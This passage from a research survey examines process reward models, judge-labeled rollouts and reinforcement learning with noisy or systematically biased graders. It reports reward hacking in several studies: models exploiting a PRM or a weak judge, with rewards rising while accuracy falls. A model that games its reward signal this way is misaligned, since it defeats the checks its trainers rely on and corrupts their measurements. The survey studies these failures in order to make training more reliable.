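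To improve on this, the researchers put about 13 solutions in the same prompt, so that the labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions that score well together. The model also gives a high score to labeling every solution the same way, so they added a penalty when more than about three quarters of the error positions in a batch are at the extremes.

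The PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same model judging each solution separately, and it scored higher on all four parts. The largest gains were on olympiad problems. Both averages are well below SPARK's, perhaps because the judge in SPARK was larger and reasoned before giving its verdict.

The unsupervised PRM worked better as a training reward than these scores suggest. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it ran to the end and gave 82.9% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for exact-answer rewards. Training with an otherwise identical PRM built from human labels failed within 50 rounds because the model learned to exploit it, so the labels closest to human judgment don't always make the safest reward.

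### Whole solutions and steps outside mathematics

The argument that finished results are easier to judge has some support. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people and GPT-OSS-20B independently checked 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the solution met an item, and 80.7% of the time on which step the item belonged to. Part of the difference is expected because the second question has more possible answers. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had models verify both outcomes and processes in mathematics, instruction following, code and science, and found that the better approach depended heavily on the domain.

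Lee, Lee and colleagues provide the broadest comparison outside mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B labeled their steps directly. The researchers trained some verifiers on the step labels and others on whether the final answers were correct, then used the verifiers to choose among several solutions.

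In mathematics, where people had labeled the steps, classifiers trained on step labels did better than those trained on final answers. Across the 14 subjects, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well. The best verifier overall wrote out its reasoning and then judged the whole solution, while the version that judged each step wasn't competitive.

Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy step labels. To test this, they randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The step-level classifier got much worse, but a verifier that wrote out step-by-step checks was more robust. Random flips, like MAHALO's random picks, are a milder test than a judge's consistent mistakes.

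Long solutions are a further problem when the weakest step decides the score. A verifier with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step would flag at least one step in 40% of correct ten-step solutions and 79% of correct thirty-step ones. The researchers prove, under assumptions about how step errors combine, that the expected squared error in the log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. In their experiments, the step-level verifiers lost accuracy on longer solutions.

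The comparison used outcome labels from an answer key and step labels from a model, so it shows that exact labels for whole solutions can be more useful than noisy labels for steps. It doesn't establish that rollouts are better when they are graded by a judge that only has to assess finished results, because both kinds of labels would then be noisy.

The target also favored whole-solution verifiers. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench cases, a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. Step-level verifiers did particularly badly on these because the test counted the solutions as correct, so a verifier that rejected one for its wrong step would be marked wrong despite being right about the step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy because the two measure different properties.

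### Tutoring dialogues without rollouts

MAHALO is the only system that used a judge both ways, on rollouts in mathematics and directly on prefixes in tutoring. For tutoring, Shen and colleagues had 1,362 conversations about Python programming, averaging eight turns. Continuing these properly would have required real students, so the judge graded each prefix as it stood, and its verdict became the label.

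Shen and colleagues describe judging steps directly as giving up the robustness of rollouts to save computation. They suggest careful calibration, several judges and multiple annotators to reduce the extra noise. The tutoring judge was 66% accurate on new samples, compared with 75.8% for the mathematics judge, but we can't tell from these figures whether skipping rollouts caused the difference.

In tutoring, the judge's verdict is the label, so the labels are about 66% accurate. In mathematics, the judge is 75.8% accurate on whole solutions, but each step's label combines eight verdicts. Nobody compared those step labels with human ones. Their accuracy could be higher than 75.8%, because voting removes some errors, or lower, because an engaging solution can contain a dull step.

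The tests also differed in difficulty, since the tutoring judge graded real conversations and the mathematics judge graded solutions written in two opposite styles. If the mathematics figure comes from calibration samples, the comparable tutoring figure is 80%, which is higher.

Shen and colleagues could have compared the two methods more fairly. They simulated the student's next turn to evaluate their tutoring models, so they could have used the same simulated student to produce short rollouts for some of the conversations and had people label the tutor's turns. The simulated student would have added its own errors, as in CollabLLM, but the test would have compared both methods on the same turns.

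### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, has the same judge grade both the steps and rollouts from those steps, and scores both sets of labels against human step labels. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they graded the rollouts against an answer key and compared the PRMs trained on the labels rather than the labels themselves.

Mathematics would be the easiest place to start, since ProcessBench and PRM800K already contain the human labels. The judge would not see the answer key, either when grading completions or when judging steps directly. The experiment should test direct judging with several votes per step as well as with a single call, because otherwise rollouts might do better only because they use eight verdicts instead of one. Grading the same rollouts with an exact checker would separate the judge's errors from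 the completer's.

Grading the completions would be cheap. Sampling eight completions per step for 400 solutions of ten steps each gives 32,000 results to grade. At 1,000 tokens per result and the prices in Norman and colleagues' study, grading them would cost between $5 and $160. Generating the completions would take additional computing time.

A result in mathematics might not carry over to tutoring or writing, where a step's value depends more on what follows. In those areas, people would have to label both whether a step is good in itself and whether it helped the finished work. For example, they could label a clarifying question as good in itself even though it didn't help because the user had already answered it.

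## Training experiments with corrupted rewards

Errors in step labels matter mainly because a model learns from them. When Lee, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped human step labels, their step-level classifier became much worse. In better-controlled experiments, researchers corrupt the grades of whole answers during reinforcement learning. They choose the errors themselves and keep an exact checker aside to measure what the model has learned. But a grade for a whole answer isn't a step label, and some of these results apply to step labels better than others.

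Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a grader rewards each one, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

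### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out what random grading errors do to this process. The average gap in reward between good and bad answers is J. Subtracting the group mean removes any generosity that applies to all answers, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns the gap into J/σ. If the model solves a problem with probability v, then v changes at a speed proportional to

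(J/σ) × v²(1 − v)²

When J is above zero, v rises toward 1. When J is zero, v has no tendency to rise or fall, and when J is below zero, v falls toward 0.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at random. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. After two passes through the problems, the averages over five runs were:

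| J | α | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

Between the two graders with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. A possible reason is that when most answers are wrong, a grader with many false positives rewards a lot of them, which raises σ and, according to the formula, slows learning. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is 0.44 for the lenient grader and 0.19 for the strict one, so the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast with the strict grader at first. But the formula assumes large groups. With eight answers per group, the strict grader would often reject all of them, leaving the model nothing to learn from, which probably narrows the difference.

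Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not its final success rate, as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to show the final result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on grade-school word problems with two small models, and the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also proves that random errors lower the final success rate when training includes a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The equations of Rad and colleagues give the same result, but their experiments left the penalty out.

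Constant error rates are in one way less of a problem for step labels. A PRM trained on soft labels learns α + Jv. If GRPO then normalizes its scores within a group, subtracting the mean removes α and dividing by the standard deviation removes J, which leaves the same advantages as exact labels would give. Labeling with a noisy judge still requires extra rollouts.

### Errors that a whole group shares

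In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared two kinds of random error on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In one setting, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers with probability p. In another, they inverted the results of individual answers with the same probability.

With the group errors, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is still possible at that rate.

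At a 10% noise rate, errors on individual answers or tests lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, while group errors lowered it by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. If the grader inverts every verdict in 10% of groups, it ranks the answers perfectly in the other 90%. If it instead flips each verdict independently with 10% probability, it rewards the correct answer 90% of the time but also rewards an average of 0.7 wrong answers per group, so about 44% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

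A grader is unlikely to reject all the good answers in a group and accept all the bad ones. It is more likely to accept or reject every answer, in which case the model learns nothing from the group. Plesner and colleagues calculate how often each outcome occurs if one random draw decides whether the grader accepts all the bad answers in a group and another decides whether it rejects all the good ones. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.10, the good answers score higher in 67.5% of groups, all answers score the same in 30%, and the bad answers score higher in 2.5%.

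Errors shared by all eight rollouts from a prefix can distort a step label, even though they would cancel in GRPO. GRPO would score those rollouts relative to one another, whereas a step label averages their grades, so the shared error remains in the label. GRPO's tolerance of shared errors carries over to step labels only when the error affects all the steps under comparison equally, for example when a judge penalizes the format of an entire solution.

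The experiment also drew new reward errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could cancel over time. A stored step label, by contrast, keeps the same error on every pass through the data, so training can average it out only across similar prefixes whose errors differ.

### Errors that training can amplify

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on the answer. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on some feature, such as formatting, that a model can learn to produce or avoid. They trained two models on arithmetic problems and built different errors into an exact checker.

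Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the J formula predicts. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it. Even when a grader at first rejected nearly every correct answer because of a surface feature, the models learned to avoid the feature and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with one false-positive rule and 0.6% with another. Under the first rule, the model learned a habit that always earned the reward, so further training improved it little. Under the second, the rewarded habit interfered with solving the problem, and the model lost abilities it already had.

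To predict which would happen, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that an exact grader would give to answers containing the rewarded feature. When this average was negative, training tended to collapse if the feature was common at the start, while rare features mostly faded away. When the average was positive, training usually reached a plateau, even for some rare features.

The initial error rates predicted training results poorly. In one comparison, one grader wrongly accepted only some of the answers that another wrongly accepted, so it started with a lower α and a higher J, but training with it went worse. When wrong acceptances are systematic, α can climb toward 1 as the model changes, so J measured before training describes only the start of training. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

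This distinction matters for step labels because a judge's mistakes are rarely random in this sense. If the judge tends to approve solutions that sound authoritative, the labels will favor steps that sound authoritative, and so will a PRM trained on them. Training a model against the PRM can then make the mistake more common, which training the PRM itself can't do because its labels are already fixed.

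### Random flips and wrong answer keys

The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* seems to contradict *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as the answer key. Earlier work had reported good results with such data, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were unsuitable, mostly because they were correct. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

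A model trained only on wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged over several benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the two papers' conflicting results to the kind of noise, which seems right. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, while a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and it is one the model already tends to give. The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model could earn reward by repeating its own mistakes.

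Applying the J formula to each problem separately shows the effect of wrong answer keys. Grading against a wrong key rejects every correct answer, so β = 1 and J = −α, where α is the share of wrong answers that match the key. A data set with 10% wrong keys can therefore have a high average J even though J is negative on one problem in ten.

The results are also closer than the titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is modest, and the two papers used different tasks and models. The choice of model matters a great deal. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise.

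Human errors in real training data also make models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a data set for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

A judge that always approves a certain kind of flawed argument makes errors more like those of a wrong answer key than like random noise. The damage to a process reward model (PRM) should depend on how often such arguments occur and whether the completer tends to write them. Zhu and Kang leave the effect on PRMs to future work.

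### Corrections that need known error rates

Even if we know α and β, correcting each reward as we would a single label, by subtracting α and dividing by J, has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The corrections that researchers have tested therefore act after that step, on the size of the update.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates a reward model's error rates from labeled examples and uses them to rescale the updates. With real reward models, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in coding. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward version needs both error rates and becomes noisy when J is small. The forward version needs only β and held up better under heavy noise.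 They estimated β during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based program had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Such a change can help if noise has made the updates too weak, particularly when a penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point, but it can't identify which rewards are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates for a data set with 50% wrong keys, and it brought no consistent improvement.

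The same limit applies to step labels. If we correct every label with the same α and J, a step that misleads the judge keeps its advantage over one that doesn't. Fixing this would require separate error rates for different kinds of steps, and therefore much more human grading.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on a grader's rejections when they are more reliable than its acceptances. When a language model checked its own solutions to olympiad problems, its rejections were nearly always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions. Individual rejections could still help label steps, but hard labels would waste them, because a judge this lenient would almost never reject all eight rollouts from a hopeless prefix.

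### Using cleaner grades for finished programs

In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) correct step labels without knowing any error rates. They ask a model to write each program as a set of functions and treat each function as a step. Rollouts provide noisy labels for the partial programs, and unit tests grade the finished ones.

FunPRM gives each rollout label its own adjustable correction. The PRM takes one training step on the corrected labels and then predicts the test results of the finished programs. FunPRM calculates how each correction affected the prediction error, adjusts the corrections to reduce that error, and repeats the process. SCAN and noise-aware learning use the behavior of the completer or the PRM itself to find bad labels, while FunPRM also uses test results.

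The measured benefit of the label correction is small. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight programs for each of 131 problems, and the PRM picked one of the eight. The chosen programs solved 80.9% of the problems with the correction and 80.2% without it, a difference of one problem. The full system outperformed the other selection methods on several models, but the function-based steps may have contributed as much to that as the correction did.

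The tests directly check the PRM's predictions only for finished programs, so the correction works only to the extent that better labels for partial programs also improve those predictions.

If a judge gives every final grade, those grades mostly lose their advantage as a cleaner signal than the step labels. They could still help reduce sampling noise, because the verdict on a finished result doesn't depend on how a completer continues. But the judge's blind spots affect both the final grades and the verdicts behind the step labels. If the judge approves a persuasive but flawed essay, the method would adjust the labels of the essay's paragraphs to agree with that approval.

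People could supply the clean signal by grading some finished results. But FunPRM had a test result for every finished program in its training data, and a few hundred human grades would be too little data to estimate thousands of separate corrections well. Learning a few shared corrections, such as one for each type of step, would probably work better, but nobody seems to have tested this with a language model as the judge.

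### Fixed labels and a judge in the loop

A team can use the judge once, to label a fixed set of rollouts for training a PRM, or keep the judge in the training loop to grade new rollouts after every update to the model.

When the labels are fixed, their error rates don't change, so estimates of α and β from a human-graded sample of the same rollouts remain valid for that data set. People can also find and correct a group of bad labels before training. If the PRM only chooses among a few candidates from a model that doesn't change, there is a limit to how much its mistakes can grow.

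This protection ends once the process reward model (PRM) is used as a reward. The model being trained starts to write steps unlike those in the labeled data, and it can learn to produce what the PRM overrates. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Agrawal and colleagues used PRM scores as rewards for whole answers. In the run that collapsed, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another study, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained by training against a PRM.

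Using a judge throughout training avoids one of these problems, because the judge grades what the model currently writes. But α can change with every update. It could rise even if the model never learns to exploit the judge, since stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests used in training with a judge, a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, so false positives seem likelier to be the problem than false negatives, but there was only one run with each judge.

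Rubric judges show a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi's survey also describes a separate study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. MAHALO's engagement judge was less than 81% accurate, but a cut-off from one task may not apply to another.

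Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with an exact one. When they used the exact grader on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases, the models kept producing the feature that the faulty grader wrongly rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

Human graders could replace the exact checker, but they would be expensive. These runs had 500 training steps with 256 answers each, so grading the answers from every tenth training step would take 12,800 human judgments, or $64,000 at $5 each. Grading every second training step would cost $320,000. Neither figure includes rollouts to value individual reasoning steps.
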